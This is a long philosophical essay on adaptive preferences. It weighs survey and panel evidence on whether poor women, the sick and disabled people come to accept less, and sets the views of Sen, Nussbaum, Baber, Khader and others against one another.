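Within Kerala, by contrast, Dilip found that people with a better lifestyle reported more illness and more hospital stays, in a study of 24,401 people in 1995–96 (*Understanding levels of morbidity and hospitalization in Kerala, India*). People in the highest spending group were 41% more likely to report an illness than those in the lowest. Dilip suggested that better access to health care could artificially create such differences, which is close to Sen's idea.

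Even so, Sen and Subramanian can both be right, because Sen compared states and Subramanian compared people with different amounts of schooling. The invented figures below describe two states, one with good clinics and one with poor ones.

| Invented group | Actually ill | Share of the ill who say so | Report illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good clinics, little schooling | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| Good clinics, more schooling | 20% | 95% | 19% |
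| Poor clinics, little schooling | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Poor clinics, more schooling | 30% | 40% | 12% |

In each state, people with little schooling report more illness, as Subramanian and colleagues found. Yet people in the state with poor clinics report less illness than people in the other, as Sen found, although both schooling groups there are sicker. In that state, the real gap between the two groups is twenty percentage points, but the reported gap is three. So a survey can show the correct direction of a health inequality and still badly understate its size.

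Examining people can show how much illness they miss. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared Indians' reports of hypertension and lung disease with diagnostic tests on the same people, and found that the reports substantially understated both diseases. Vellakkal, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Socioeconomic inequalities in non-communicable diseases prevalence in India*, warned that unequal access to health care biases self-reports of chronic disease, although one of them had defended self-reports four years earlier. Chen and Mahal (2010), in *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly*, used objective indicators of disability and illness to separate health from how people report it, and found that the region where elderly women live generally affects how they perceive their health. These women are closer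 to Sen's widows than the average respondent in a national survey is.

Sen was therefore right that people's reports leave out a lot of illness, especially illness that needs a diagnosis. But hypertension often has no symptoms, and a professor who never has her blood pressure taken won't know she has it either. People can be unaware of an illness without having lowered their expectations. To find out whether deprived people become content with less, we need to follow their satisfaction over time.

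### Do people get used to being poor?

*Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data* (Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi, 2014) uses a German survey that interviews the same people every year and covered about 54,000 adults between 1985 and 2012. Respondents rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. The paper counts a person as poor if her household income, adjusted for household size, was below 60% of the national median. It compares each person's ratings with her own ratings at other times, so a naturally cheerful temperament couldn't distort the result.

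Poverty lowered satisfaction, and deeper poverty lowered it more. In their basic model, the estimated effect is

change in satisfaction = −0.138 − 0.429 × *d*,

where *d* is how far the person's income falls short of the poverty line, as a share of the line. Someone just under the line has a *d* of almost zero and loses about 0.14 points. Someone with half the poverty-line income loses 0.138 + 0.429 × 0.5, or about 0.35 points, which is roughly the drop that follows separation from a spouse.

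Clark and colleagues looked for adaptation in 8,115 spells of poverty whose start they could observe. They estimated the loss separately for people who had been poor for less than a year, for one to two years and so on, up to five years or more. If people got used to poverty, the loss should shrink towards zero, but it stayed at around 0.2 to 0.3 points throughout. Women who had been poor for five years or more recovered somewhat, but this came from those who were sixty or older when they became poor, and Clark and colleagues suspect that widowhood may explain it. Fewer than 300 of the roughly 4,600 spells among women lasted five years or more. The 2016 journal version also reports little evidence of adaptation within a spell of poverty.

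Clark and colleagues checked several ways the result might be misleading. Poverty might deepen over time and cancel out any adaptation, but allowing for its current depth made no difference. The result might also reflect job loss, since earlier studies had found that people don't adapt to unemployment. But fewer than one in ten spells of poverty began with unemployment, and satisfaction recovered more in those spells than in others, probably because many of the people found work while staying poor. People who adapt well might also escape poverty sooner and drop out of the comparison, but leaving out the shorter spells produced the same flat pattern.

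The finding is more surprising because people seem to adapt to ordinary changes in income. Di Tella and colleagues, using the same German survey, had found complete adaptation within four years. But most of the changes they studied were not falls into poverty. Clark and colleagues found that a drop into poverty reduced satisfaction about twice as much as a drop that left the person above the poverty line.

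This is evidence against the claim that people generally become satisfied with poverty if it lasts a few years. Clark and colleagues say that the candidates for the "happy slave" in their data are not so happy. They add that this holds whether or not satisfaction scores measure real feelings, because scores would also have risen if people had merely begun to use the scale differently.

But the study doesn't cover the people Sen was most worried about. Clark and colleagues could tell how long someone had been poor only if they saw her become poor, so they left out spells of poverty that were already under way when a person joined the survey. A woman who had been poor since birth would not appear in the test. Those who do appear had once been better off, and their real income fell by more than 40% on average when they became poor. They clearly remembered what they had lost, while a widow in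 Singur who had never seen a doctor had no such memory. The study also used data from Germany, where poverty rarely means famine.

The survey could also miss fast adaptation. It interviews people once a year, so the first measurement can come months after a person's income falls. If she adapted a good deal in those months, the survey would record only the remaining loss in satisfaction. The recorded loss is modest. A person who rated her life at 7 before she became poor would rate it at about 6.7 or 6.8 afterwards, and most readers who saw only the later number wouldn't guess that she was living in poverty. Sen's complaint that deprivation "may not at all show up" in satisfaction is therefore too strong for these Germans, because their satisfaction drops and stays lower. His milder point, that satisfaction is a weak signal of how little someone has, fits the numbers quite well.

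Sen's claim about desires is largely untested, because Clark and colleagues measured satisfaction ratings, and someone can give up hope of a holiday, a car and a flat of her own without becoming any more satisfied. If many of the German poor did this, desire theorists would have a problem that can't be seen in the ratings. They would have fewer unmet wants, so a theory that counts wants would imply that their lives had improved, even though they themselves said they hadn't.

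The normative part of Sen's argument doesn't depend on how common adaptation is. Even if only one woman becomes content with hunger, we can still ask whether her contentment reduces her claim to food. But the German data weaken the practical case for ignoring satisfaction surveys. A government that used them would at least notice that its poor citizens had become less happy and stayed that way. It couldn't rely on surveys to detect every lasting misfortune, because people's ratings often recover after illness or disability. Satisfaction with better housing can fade too.

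### Equivalent income

Some welfare economists, including Marc Fleurbaey, propose comparing people by their preferences without using their level of satisfaction. They use a measure called equivalent income. Economists sometimes use the same name for income adjusted for household size, which is a different measure.

Take a woman with income *y* and health *h*, and let *h\** be full health. Her equivalent income is the amount *y\** that makes the following true by her own preferences:

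(*y\**, *h\**) is exactly as good as (*y*, *h*).

A person's equivalent income is the lowest income she would accept if it came with full health. If she earns 100 and would give up up to 40 of it to be fully healthy, her equivalent income is 60. Economists can extend the measure to housing, safety or anything else she cares about by fixing a reference level for each.

The invented cases below follow one woman who is ill and earns 100 throughout.

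| Invented case | Rating of her life | Income she says she would give up for full health | Equivalent income |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has just fallen ill | 4 | 40 | 60 |
| Her rating recovers, but she wants health as much as before | 7 | 40 | 60 |
| She comes to care less about health | 7 | 10 | 90 |
| She doesn't know that she is ill | 7 | 0 | 100 |

When only her rating recovers, her equivalent income stays at 60. This solves the problem of the clinic, because a woman who has been ill for twenty years counts as no better off than a newcomer with the same income, the same illness and the same desire to be cured. It also solves the problem of people using the scale differently, because the comparison doesn't use their ratings.

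The measure corrects much less for adapted wants. Once she cares less about health, her equivalent income rises to 90, although she is as ill as before. If she doesn't know she is ill, she will offer nothing for a cure and seem fully healthy. An economist can correct for her ignorance by examining her and asking what she would pay to be rid of the illness she has. But if she knows about her illness and has stopped minding it, the economist can correct for that only by replacing her preferences with the ones she would have had in better circumstances.

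Adaptation can also distort estimates of the trade-off. Few people can say how much income they would give up for perfect health, and someone who has been ill since childhood would have to guess what perfect health is like. Economists therefore sometimes infer the amount from satisfaction surveys, by working out how much extra income goes with the same rise in ratings as better health. A uniform rise in everyone's ratings doesn't affect this estimate. But if people's ratings adapt to illness more than to low income, the estimated amount will be too low, and the sick will be judged better off than they are.

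Supporters of the capability approach have a further objection. Suppose one woman earns 110 and another, who is in worse health, earns 100. The richer woman cares a lot about health and would give up 50 to be well, so her equivalent income is 60. The poorer woman has learned not to think about her health and would give up only 10, so hers is 90. Equivalent income therefore ranks the poorer, sicker woman as better off. Fleurbaey and others who favor the measure can defend this ranking as a consequence of taking people's own priorities seriously. The ranking is easier to accept if the poorer woman is a nun who thought hard about what she wanted. If she is a widow who never expected to be well, the measure is unfair to her in much the way that Sen said satisfaction is.

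## Jayamma and Vasanti: women who accept less

The Singur survey recorded how ill the widows said they were, but not what they wanted. In the late 1990s Martha Nussbaum talked with poor women in India about their lives. Her accounts of two of them, Jayamma and Vasanti, have become the standard cases in the debate over women who seem to accept too little.

Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala. Women there earned less than men for heavier work and had no chance of promotion, and at home she put up with an unfair division of the family's money. Baber's *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017) quotes Nussbaum, who writes that Jayamma "didn't even waste mental energy getting upset", because she knew this was how things were and would be. Nussbaum thought Jayamma had no concept of herself as a person with rights, and so no sense that anyone was wronging her.

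Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who beat her. According to Nussbaum, she seems to have thought that abuse was "painful and bad", but part of women's lot in life, something that came with depending on men and leaving one's own family for a husband's. She thought this especially before her husband's vasectomy, when she still hoped for children. She eventually left him and now has firm views about her bodily integrity. With her friend Kokila, she helps other battered women report their cases and goads the police into acting.

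Vasanti never stopped wanting the beatings to end, since she thought them bad all along. But if Nussbaum is right, she lacked the idea that she was entitled to better. Jayamma is closer to the quieter fox, because Nussbaum says she didn't spend time yearning for another way to live. Nussbaum also met severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about this until a government "consciousness-raising" programme arrived. They then pressed the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor.

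### Acceptance and entitlement

Suppose a labour ministry decides what the women at the kiln are owed by asking whether they object to their wages. Jayamma doesn't object, so the ministry leaves the wages alone. But her acceptance comes from seeing for decades that women's pay stays low whatever they think of it. The ministry would be treating an effect of the low pay as a reason to keep it low, much as Elster's utilitarian did when she excluded the fox from the grapes.

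Measuring the women's distress might not help. Nussbaum opens one version of her argument with a story by Rabindranath Tagore, in which a wife remembers the unsanitary women's quarters of her husband's house. A doctor assumed the quarters caused the women constant pain. The wife says he was wrong, because neglect "does not seem unjust" to people with low self-regard and so doesn't hurt them.

Nussbaum's alternative is a list of ten central capabilities, and every government should secure a minimum level of each for every citizen. They are life of a normal length; bodily health; bodily integrity; use of the senses, imagination and thought; emotional attachment; practical reason; affiliation with others; a relationship with other species and nature; play; and control over one's political and material surroundings. A government can't make up for a shortfall in one by supplying more of another.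 Even though both women accepted their situations, Vasanti was below the minimum for bodily integrity while her husband beat her, and Jayamma was below the minimum for control over her surroundings, which includes seeking work on equal terms with others.

In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* (2001), Nussbaum accepts that anyone who defends universal norms must treat some existing preferences as a bad basis for policy, including other people's preferences about women. A husband who wants his wife kept at home has also adapted his preferences, in his case to having power, and a government that added up everyone's wants would have to count his.

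The list protects opportunities without telling adults how to use them, so a woman with the right to vote can stay at home on polling day. This is Nussbaum's main defence against the charge of paternalism, and it works well for Jayamma, who could turn down a promotion. It works less well when a group objects to the opportunity itself. Parents who want no girl in the village to marry without permission lose something when a law lets their daughters refuse a match, even if no daughter ever does.

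Nussbaum still gives informed desire a supporting role. If people kept rejecting an item on her list of central capabilities when they were well informed and nobody was intimidating them, she would have a reason to doubt the item. She also thinks a political order can't last unless people come to want what it protects, and she expects people who have had the central capabilities to want to keep them. But desire isn't decisive, because she counts it only under conditions that already include equality and respect.

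Nussbaum's argument is about what governments owe people, so it leaves part of the question about wellbeing open. A desire theorist could accept her whole list as a guide to justice and still think Jayamma's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. To refute the theory, Nussbaum would need a case in which a woman had everything she wanted, or everything she would want with better information, and was still badly off.

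### Making the best of a bad set of options

The philosopher Harriet Baber denies that Jayamma and Vasanti are counterexamples to theories that base well-being on preferences. She thinks both women are badly off because they don't have what they prefer, so such a theory gives the right answer about them.

Baber's argument depends on separating desire from preference. She takes Elster and Nussbaum to use "desire" for something a person feels, such as a craving that turns into frustration when nothing satisfies it. A preference, on her account, is a disposition to choose. A person prefers *x* to *y* if she would choose *x* over *y* after due deliberation and with all the relevant information. She needn't feel anything about *x*, and she may never have heard of it. Baber's example is a student who takes Spanish because she doesn't know that Sanskrit exists, though she would choose Sanskrit if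 she did.

Vasanti's choice then looks quite ordinary. She preferred a life without beatings, but she believed that leaving would make her homeless, and she dreaded homelessness more than the beatings, so she stayed. Contrary to custom, her own family took her back when she left. Once she knew that she could have a home without beatings, she chose it, without changing how she ranked her options.

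Baber ranks Jayamma's outcomes in a similar way. From best to worst, they are a better job without frustration, her present job without frustration, and her present job with frustration. Jayamma looked at how life went for women like her and concluded that she couldn't get a better job. Getting upset would only have moved her from the second outcome to the worst. Baber thinks that anyone with the same evidence might reason this way, and that Nussbaum is wrong to treat this sensible reasoning as a sign of damage.

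This also explains why giving up a want is usually a poor substitute for satisfying it. Baber, a dieter, no longer craves cheese, but she would still choose it if a treatment let her eat it without gaining weight, so she would be better off with the treatment. Likewise, Jayamma would be better off with a better job even if she is at peace with the one she has.

Baber's defence is strong, but it doesn't protect every desire theory. She says in a footnote that by preferences she means informed ones. She therefore gives up the view that satisfying actual wants is enough, which was the view that the contented poor seemed to refute. Under a theory of informed wants, Jayamma is badly off only if she would choose differently with better information. The philosopher Anita Superson doubts that information alone would correct desires that oppression has shaped.

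Baber's evidence about what the women would choose is also uneven. Vasanti's leaving is good evidence of what she preferred, but Baber is guessing, though very plausibly, that Jayamma "would jump at" a better job. Baber complains that Nussbaum never asked the women what they understood by rights, and calls her claims about Jayamma's thinking "highly speculative". The same complaint applies to the preference ranking that Baber wrote on Jayamma's behalf.

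Baber illustrates a real change of preference with a 1973 bank robbery in Stockholm. Several hostages grew attached to the robbers, rejected the government's help and defended their captors after being freed. One of them, Kristin Ehnmark, begged the prime minister by telephone to let her leave with the robbers, and said years later that in such a situation your values change. Baber argues that Nussbaum reports no such change in the Indian women, who took better options when these became available.

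Nussbaum does report a milder change in Vasanti, who she says once "did not think this way" about her bodily integrity. But a woman can dislike being hit before she comes to believe that nobody has the right to hit her. Baber is probably right about Vasanti's preference, and Nussbaum may well be right about what Vasanti thought she was owed.

Surveys about wife-beating raise the same problem on a larger scale. Baber cites figures showing that in each of 19 countries, at least a third of women said a husband can be justified in beating his wife. In Rwanda, 96% did. Baber suspects that many of them were describing the local rules, because someone who has never met another code of conduct may not separate what people around her permit from what is right. She points out that the answers can change quickly. The share of women in Nigeria who accepted wife-beating fell from 44% in 2003 to 21% in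 2013, and in Benin it fell from 39% to 10% over a similar period.

These falls suggest that the attitudes were not deeply fixed, though some respondents may have learned only what interviewers hope to hear. Baber quotes a study of seven African countries which found that schooling beyond the primary level and household wealth were the most consistent predictors of rejecting wife-beating. In many of the countries, women who worked for pay were at least as likely to justify it as women who didn't. This is hard to explain by women's options alone, since a wage should make it easier to leave a violent husband. It fits better with Baber's point about ignorance of other norms, and also fits Nussbaum's view that women need to learn what they are entitled to.

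The disagreement about what to do is sharper than the disagreement about theory. Baber finds talk of "deformed" preferences patronising and insulting, because it implies that poor women need therapy from the better-off. She would give them money and public goods such as decent roads, reliable electricity and adequate policing. Cash would have helped Vasanti, who feared destitution, but it would have done less about the kiln's unequal wages. Those stay unequal until somebody demands a change, and a woman who thinks low pay is just how things are has less reason to demand one.

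### Bargains with custom

Jayamma's options were so poor that almost any outsider would want better ones for her. The philosopher Uma Narayan discusses women whose position is harder to judge, the Pirzadi women of a Sufi Muslim community in India, who live in relative seclusion at home and veil in public. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, these women say openly that seclusion severely limits their schooling and movement and makes them depend on men. They also say that the veil signals modesty and gives them a higher standing than other Muslim women.

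Narayan concludes that they are not "compliant dupes of patriarchy". They know what they give up under the custom and what they get in return, and they bargain within it. She counts a person's choice as autonomous if she is a normal adult without serious cognitive or emotional impairment and nobody is literally coercing her. Jayamma easily passes this test. Vasanti's case is less clear, because a man who beats his wife may well be coercing her.

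Narayan sets the bar low because she wants to limit the state's power to override people's choices. A low bar makes sense for that purpose, but it is less useful for finding out how a custom has affected someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of an eighteen-year-old student who does well in her studies and has many friends, but feels bad about herself because she doesn't have "the right look", and spends a great deal of time and money on her hair, make-up and body. Nobody coerces her and nothing is wrong with her mind. Yet it is plausible that she has absorbed the fashion industry's idea of what a woman is worth, and that she would be better off without it.

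Narayan complains that Western feminists exaggerate constraint when writing about other cultures and exaggerate choice when writing about their own. Lemay (2020), in *Erreur de diagnostic*, takes up this complaint and compares an Asian woman who eats less than her husband with a Western woman who risks her health for cosmetic surgery. If the first woman's preference is suspect because of the norms behind it, the second woman's may be too. Lemay thinks philosophers can discuss adaptive preferences without setting out to "save" non-Western women from their traditions, if they hold to a weak form of universalism. But she warns that an observer who expects to find oppression may see it where there is none, and may then give a woman's own judgement less weight than it deserves.

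The Pirzadi women's bargain is a package of seclusion and respect, which matters for judging their wellbeing. A woman may prefer being secluded and respected to moving freely without respect, and still prefer to have both respect and free movement. Her understanding of the bargain doesn't make it a good one. Part of what she gains is a rank above other women, which can't be given to everyone and would vanish if the custom did. If the woman wants that rank, a desire theorist has to count its loss, while an objective-list theorist may not.

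Alison Jaggar makes a related criticism of the list of capabilities. Nussbaum presents the list as the product of years of discussion across cultures and says that it is open to revision. Jaggar objects that Nussbaum, who wrote the list, also decides which discussions count and whose desires are informed. If women in a village meeting disagree about an item, Nussbaum can cite those who accept it as support and attribute the others' objections to adaptation, so she is unlikely to learn by this method if her list is wrong.

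Jaggar's objection to the method is a good one, but it doesn't show that any item on the list is mistaken. Whoever drew up the list, it would be hard to find people who have experienced both malnutrition and having enough food and prefer malnutrition. Other items are more open to dispute. Baber mentions living with concern for animals and nature, which suits city dwellers who like hiking better than herders who lose livestock to predators. She also asks what counts as a life of normal length, since 85 years is normal in a rich country but would have been extraordinary for most of history. Jaggar's objection is strongest for items like these, which someone with a different life might reasonably have written differently.

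### Living badly without lacking autonomy

Serene Khader developed her account in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), largely in answer to such criticisms of Sen and Nussbaum. If a woman eats last and least because she thinks her husband deserves more food, her preference would meet all three of Khader's conditions for being suspect. It conflicts with basic flourishing, because she goes hungry. It formed in a family where girls always got less. And she would probably eat more if food were plentiful and her daughters-in-law ate as much as their husbands.

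A nun who fasts may also go hungry, but she chose her life from good alternatives and wouldn't give it up if those alternatives improved. The economist Bina Agarwal questioned whether poor women who eat less believe they deserve less, since a woman can comply in public without agreeing. Khader's conditions require an observer to find out whether she agrees.

Khader doesn't say that such a woman lacks autonomy. Many women with these preferences have thought about them and endorse them, so on several theories of autonomy their preferences are their own. Marilyn Friedman, for instance, argues that a woman could reflect critically on her alternatives, reject them, and stay with an abusive partner. Women are also usually resigned about only some parts of their lives. The woman who eats last may run the household accounts and fight hard to keep her daughter in school. If an aid worker decides that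 she can't govern her own life, he will be tempted to stop consulting her, even though she knows more than he does about what would help.

Khader instead says that the woman is living badly in some respect and would probably choose to live better if she could. That gives an aid worker a reason to talk to her and improve her conditions, but does not entitle the worker to overrule her. A review of *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that Khader wants only a vague and minimal notion of flourishing, and spends more effort on how outsiders go wrong. They may mistake a constraint for a preference, which Khader calls "psychologizing the structural". They may overlook what the woman gets in exchange for what she gives up. Or they may fail to recognise flourishing when it takes an unfamiliar form.

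Baber accuses Nussbaum of the first mistake in Jayamma's case, so Khader and Baber agree on more than their theories suggest. They differ over what to call a forced choice. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* describes a woman who can't feed her daughter and wants her to marry a man with a steady income, because the girl's survival depends on it. Khader's taxonomy counts some such forced trade-offs as adaptive preferences. The paper argues that the label should cover psychological traits, and that this mother has no such trait. That seems right if the purpose is to explain her choice, since she wants her daughter to live and that desire hasn't weakened. An aid worker needs the distinction less, because food would help the family either way.

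Khader's reference to flourishing is less helpful in a dispute about wellbeing, as Thomas Hill's invented Deferential Wife shows. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his job and tends not to form interests of her own. She counts any she does form as less important than his. She seems to identify wholeheartedly with this life. On Khader's account, her preference is suspect if her deference conflicts with basic flourishing. But a desire theorist who thinks the wife is doing well will deny the conflict, and Khader's definition gives him no independent reason to change his mind, though the prediction that she would want more in better conditions might give him one.

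In *False Consciousness for Liberals* (2020), David Enoch argues that what undermines the autonomy of an adaptive preference is injustice's role in causing it. Two women might each stop hoping for a better job, one because she lives on a remote island with a single employer who pays everyone equally, and the other because the kiln where she works reserves the good jobs for men. For Enoch, the second woman's acceptance is suspect in a way that the first woman's isn't, even if they reasoned in the same way and feel equally content. The kiln's owner therefore can't cite her acceptance to justify her wages.

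Enoch's account explains why the employer in particular is not entitled to rely on the woman's consent, which accounts of her psychology do not. It also avoids calling her irrational. But injustice causes good preferences too. Vasanti's determination to help battered women presumably comes largely from having been beaten herself, and it would be odd to discount it for that reason. Enoch therefore needs to specify which causal routes from injustice to preference matter. His account also explains little about wellbeing. If a good job would improve both women's lives equally, the islander loses as much as the other woman by not having one, although nobody has wronged her.

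### How other people judge a woman who stays

Philosophers who argue over whether women like Vasanti are rational or free often appeal to intuition, usually their own. Chakrabarty, Eskins and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Preferences*, instead surveyed lay people about a woman who endures domestic violence. They asked whether she had adapted, whether her attitude was rational and free, whether it reflected her identity, what the right course of action would be, and who was to blame. They also varied the story's cultural setting to see whether this changed how people judged her.

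Respondents often thought the woman had adapted, and they tended to see her attitude as rational, free and a reflection of who she was. This counts against theories on which a woman who accepts abuse must be irrational or lack autonomy, at least as accounts of what most people think. Baber defends the women's rationality by denying that their preferences adapted, but the respondents seem to have thought, as Khader does, that a woman can adapt and still be rational.

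They also showed some tendency to blame the victim, and their gender and politics affected their judgements. The two findings may be connected, because someone who believes that a woman stays freely can easily come to hold her responsible for what happens to her. Writers who insist on the agency of abused women have reason to worry about this, but the survey did not show that one tendency caused the other.

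Changing the story's cultural setting made no difference. This is mildly reassuring, given Narayan's complaint that Western observers see constraint in other societies where they would see choice in their own. But this is only one story, and it concerns violence, which people may judge alike everywhere. Narayan's complaint was also about customs such as veiling, where Western readers are more likely to find the practice itself strange.

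### Testing the two readings at the kiln

Opinion surveys can't show whether a particular woman has stopped wanting something or only stopped expecting it. Baber's evidence is that the women took better options when these became available. But the fox in the fable would also jump for the grapes if someone lowered the branch, and Elster still thinks its preference adapted while the grapes were out of reach. So a woman who takes a better job may have wanted it all along or started to want it when she saw that she could have it, and an observer can't tell which without knowing what she wanted before the offer.

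The invented tests below take a worker like Jayamma, whose kiln reserves the lighter and better-paid job of moulding bricks for men.

| Invented test | If she wanted the job all along | If her want had adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Before any offer, someone asks which job she would choose if both were open to her | She names moulding | She names carrying, or has no preference |
| The kiln opens moulding to women, and nobody discusses rights with them | She applies once she believes the offer | She is slow to apply even when she believes it |
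| Women meet to discuss their rights, but moulding stays closed | Her ranking of the jobs stays the same | She begins to rank moulding higher |
| The kiln opens moulding and later closes it again | She gives up applying but still says that it is the better job | She goes back to saying that she doesn't want it |

The offer has to be believable. Baber points out that people who have always had bad luck may reasonably distrust a scheme to improve their lives, so a woman who hesitates may want the job but doubt that the foreman means it. Seeing a neighbour do the job for a month would reduce that doubt. The meetings also have to be about rights alone. The government programme in Andhra Pradesh may have taught women to think differently about their lives, but its arrival also gave them reason to expect an answer to their complaints, so either change could explain their protests.

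None of these tests would show whether Jayamma thought her treatment was wrong. To find out, someone would have to ask her whether the owner owed women the better job, not just whether she would like it. If she had always preferred moulding but never thought the owner was wronging her, Baber would be right about her preference and Nussbaum about her sense of her rights. A desire theorist could then say she was badly off because she didn't get the job she wanted most, but organisers who wanted her to join a protest would still need to tell her that she was being wronged.

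*When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women* discusses women who still prefer a subordinate place after receiving small loans meant to make them more independent. It argues that neither Nussbaum's account nor Baber's explains them well, and that philosophers should look at the recognition people get from others. A wife who defers to her husband may have her neighbours' respect, and a loan doesn't replace that respect if she loses it by defying him. Baber could reply that the loan was never the better package, because it came without respect. The reply may be correct, but unless she says before the offer what it must include, she can add another missing good whenever a woman refuses, and no refusal could ever count against her account.

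Suppose Jayamma's employer at the kiln offers her the moulding job at a man's wage, her neighbours approve, and she has seen other women do the job and knows what it is like. She turns it down and goes on carrying bricks. On Baber's account, she prefers her old job and is better off keeping it. Nussbaum could respect the refusal and still insist that her employer had owed her the offer. Only someone who thinks lighter work and higher pay are good for her whatever she prefers would say she is worse off for refusing.

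## Disabled people who rate their lives highly

Anyone who thinks Jayamma accepts too little can point to the better job she was denied at the kiln. Outsiders often make a similar judgement about disabled people who say their lives are good, pointing to the lack of an able body. Many disabled people deny that this lack makes them badly off.

For *The disability paradox*, Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 disabled people. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said that their quality of life was good or excellent, although most outsiders would think their daily lives undesirable. Gill (1999), in *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'*, reports a much wider gap. 86% of people paralysed by high spinal injuries rated their quality of life as average or better, while only 17% of emergency staff thought theirs would be after such an injury. Gill helped to compile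 these figures for Not Dead Yet, a group that campaigns against assisted suicide and had a reason to pick striking ones. But researchers without that motive have found gaps too. When Sackett and Torrance (1978) asked people to rate quality of life on dialysis from 0 to 1, dialysis patients gave their own an average of 0.56, while healthy people guessed 0.39.

One explanation is that disabled people have adapted, so their ratings understate what they have lost. Another is that outsiders are bad at predicting what disability is like. Or disabled people and outsiders may use the rating scale differently, so a disabled person's seven means the same as someone else's five. More than one of these could be true, and outsiders might mispredict because they forget that people adapt.

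### A week of moods on dialysis

*Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) compared 49 people with kidney failure with 49 healthy people of the same sex and race and similar age and education. The patients had been on dialysis for 3.3 years on average. They spent about three hours, three times a week, attached to a machine that filtered their blood, and had to keep to a strict diet. For a week, everyone carried a palmtop computer that beeped at random times through the day, and at each beep they rated the mood they had just been in from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). Faulty memory or a wish to appear happy is less likely to distort these ratings than the answer to a single question about life in general.

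| Average mood, from −2 to 2 | Dialysis patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Remembered at the end of the week | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Imagined for life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagined for a life without kidney disease | 1.16 | Not asked |

The 0.13-point difference in recorded mood was not statistically significant, though with so few people the data are also compatible with a real difference of about 0.3 points. The healthy people expected dialysis to lower their mood by much more, about a full point. They expected to feel bad on average, but the patients felt good. So outsiders do mispredict, at least about mood on dialysis.

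The patients also mispredicted, thinking they would average 1.16 if they had never been ill, when healthy people recorded 0.83. The patients seem not to have realised how far they had adapted.

Only 35% of eligible patients agreed to take part, and the miserable ones might have refused. To check, Riis and colleagues asked patients who had declined about their mood in a typical week. Their average was 0.74, about the same as the participants' average.

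People who have just become disabled can overestimate how much their lives will improve. Peeters, Smith and colleagues (2012) followed people with new disabilities, who expected to improve significantly in three areas of their lives but reported little improvement. A surgeon who tells a new patient that everyone gets used to being disabled may therefore be promising too much.

### Do patients use the scale differently?

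Riis and colleagues couldn't rule out that patients had lowered their standards, so that what they called "very pleasant" was what a healthy person would call only slightly pleasant. Later work by some of the same researchers makes this less likely but doesn't exclude it. *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) describes a test in which people with diabetes or emphysema rated 26 other circumstances, including dandruff, a long commute, an unpleasant boss and quadriplegia, before rating their own illness. If illness had made them more generous with numbers, they should have rated these circumstances higher than healthy people did. They rated only their own illness higher. They also ranked it as less severe relative to the other circumstances, which wouldn't happen if they were simply giving everything higher numbers.

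Loewenstein and Ubel also tested whether patients exaggerate their wellbeing to please whoever is asking. They telephoned people with Parkinson's disease and told half the call came from their clinic. The others thought university researchers were surveying people in the area. Both groups reported the same satisfaction with life.

Still, people do sometimes interpret the rating scale differently. Older people mean something different by "perfect health" than young people do, and so report less decline than they otherwise would. Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues (2006), in *It must be awful for them*, suggest that patients and outsiders may also start from different reference points. Someone who can walk compares losing the use of her legs with her present life and sees a loss. Someone who has used a wheelchair for twenty years takes that life as her starting point, and may think more about whether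 the lift works. The two can rate the same disability differently without either being mistaken about the facts.

Patients don't always rate their condition more favorably than the public does. *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy* (Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues, 2005) found that people in pain rated pain as worse than people without it did. The team had expected this, because pain has no clear outward sign and outsiders can easily underestimate it. So sick people don't simply give favorable ratings to whatever condition they have, and it would be wrong to lower all their ratings by a fixed amount.

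### Permanent and reversible colostomies

After a colostomy or ileostomy, waste leaves the body through an opening in the abdomen and collects in a bag. *Happily Hopeless* (Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2009) followed 71 patients who had had one of these operations for six months after they left hospital. The operation was reversible for 41 of them and permanent for 30.

| | One week | Six months |
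|---|---|---|
| Permanent: quality of life, 0 to 10 | 5.57 | 6.89 |
| Reversible: quality of life, 0 to 10 | 5.80 | 5.29 |
| Permanent: life satisfaction, 1 to 7 | 4.06 | 4.52 |
| Reversible: life satisfaction, 1 to 7 | 4.44 | 3.95 |

Only the patients who had no prospect of recovery became more satisfied. Those who could hope to recover had the same disability and reported similar trouble with symptoms, so time alone can't explain the difference. Smith and colleagues think hope made it harder to adapt. People who expect to recover may put off the painful work of accepting a loss, and they can always compare their current life with the one they expect to get back.

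This resembles the fox's case, because satisfaction rose only when the alternative was out of reach. It is also better evidence than the laboratory studies of sour grapes, since these patients had lost something important. But the study measured satisfaction, not desire, and the patients whose condition was permanent may have wanted normal bowel function back as much as ever.

The study was also small. Only 33 patients supplied usable ratings at both the start and the end, 19 with permanent operations and 14 with reversible ones. Patients weren't randomly assigned, though the groups were more comparable than they might have been because anatomy mostly determines who gets a reversible operation. By the last survey, 13 of the reversible patients had already had their operations reversed, and the team left out their later ratings. Those still waiting had started out about as satisfied as everyone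 else, but some may have been disappointed by the delay, which could explain part of the decline.

### What patients would give up to be well

To measure how much a patient still wants to be healthy, health economists use a "time trade-off". They ask a patient to imagine that she has *T* months to live, and how many of those months, *g*, she would give up to spend the rest in full health. The value of a month in her present condition, where full health counts as 1, is then

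*v* = (*T* − *g*) / *T*.

According to Loewenstein and Ubel, colostomy patients asked to imagine they had 120 months to live would give up a median of 18 months to live without a colostomy, so *v* = 102/120 = 0.85. Many dialysis patients say they would give up more than half of their remaining years. Yet both groups report moods close to those of healthy people.

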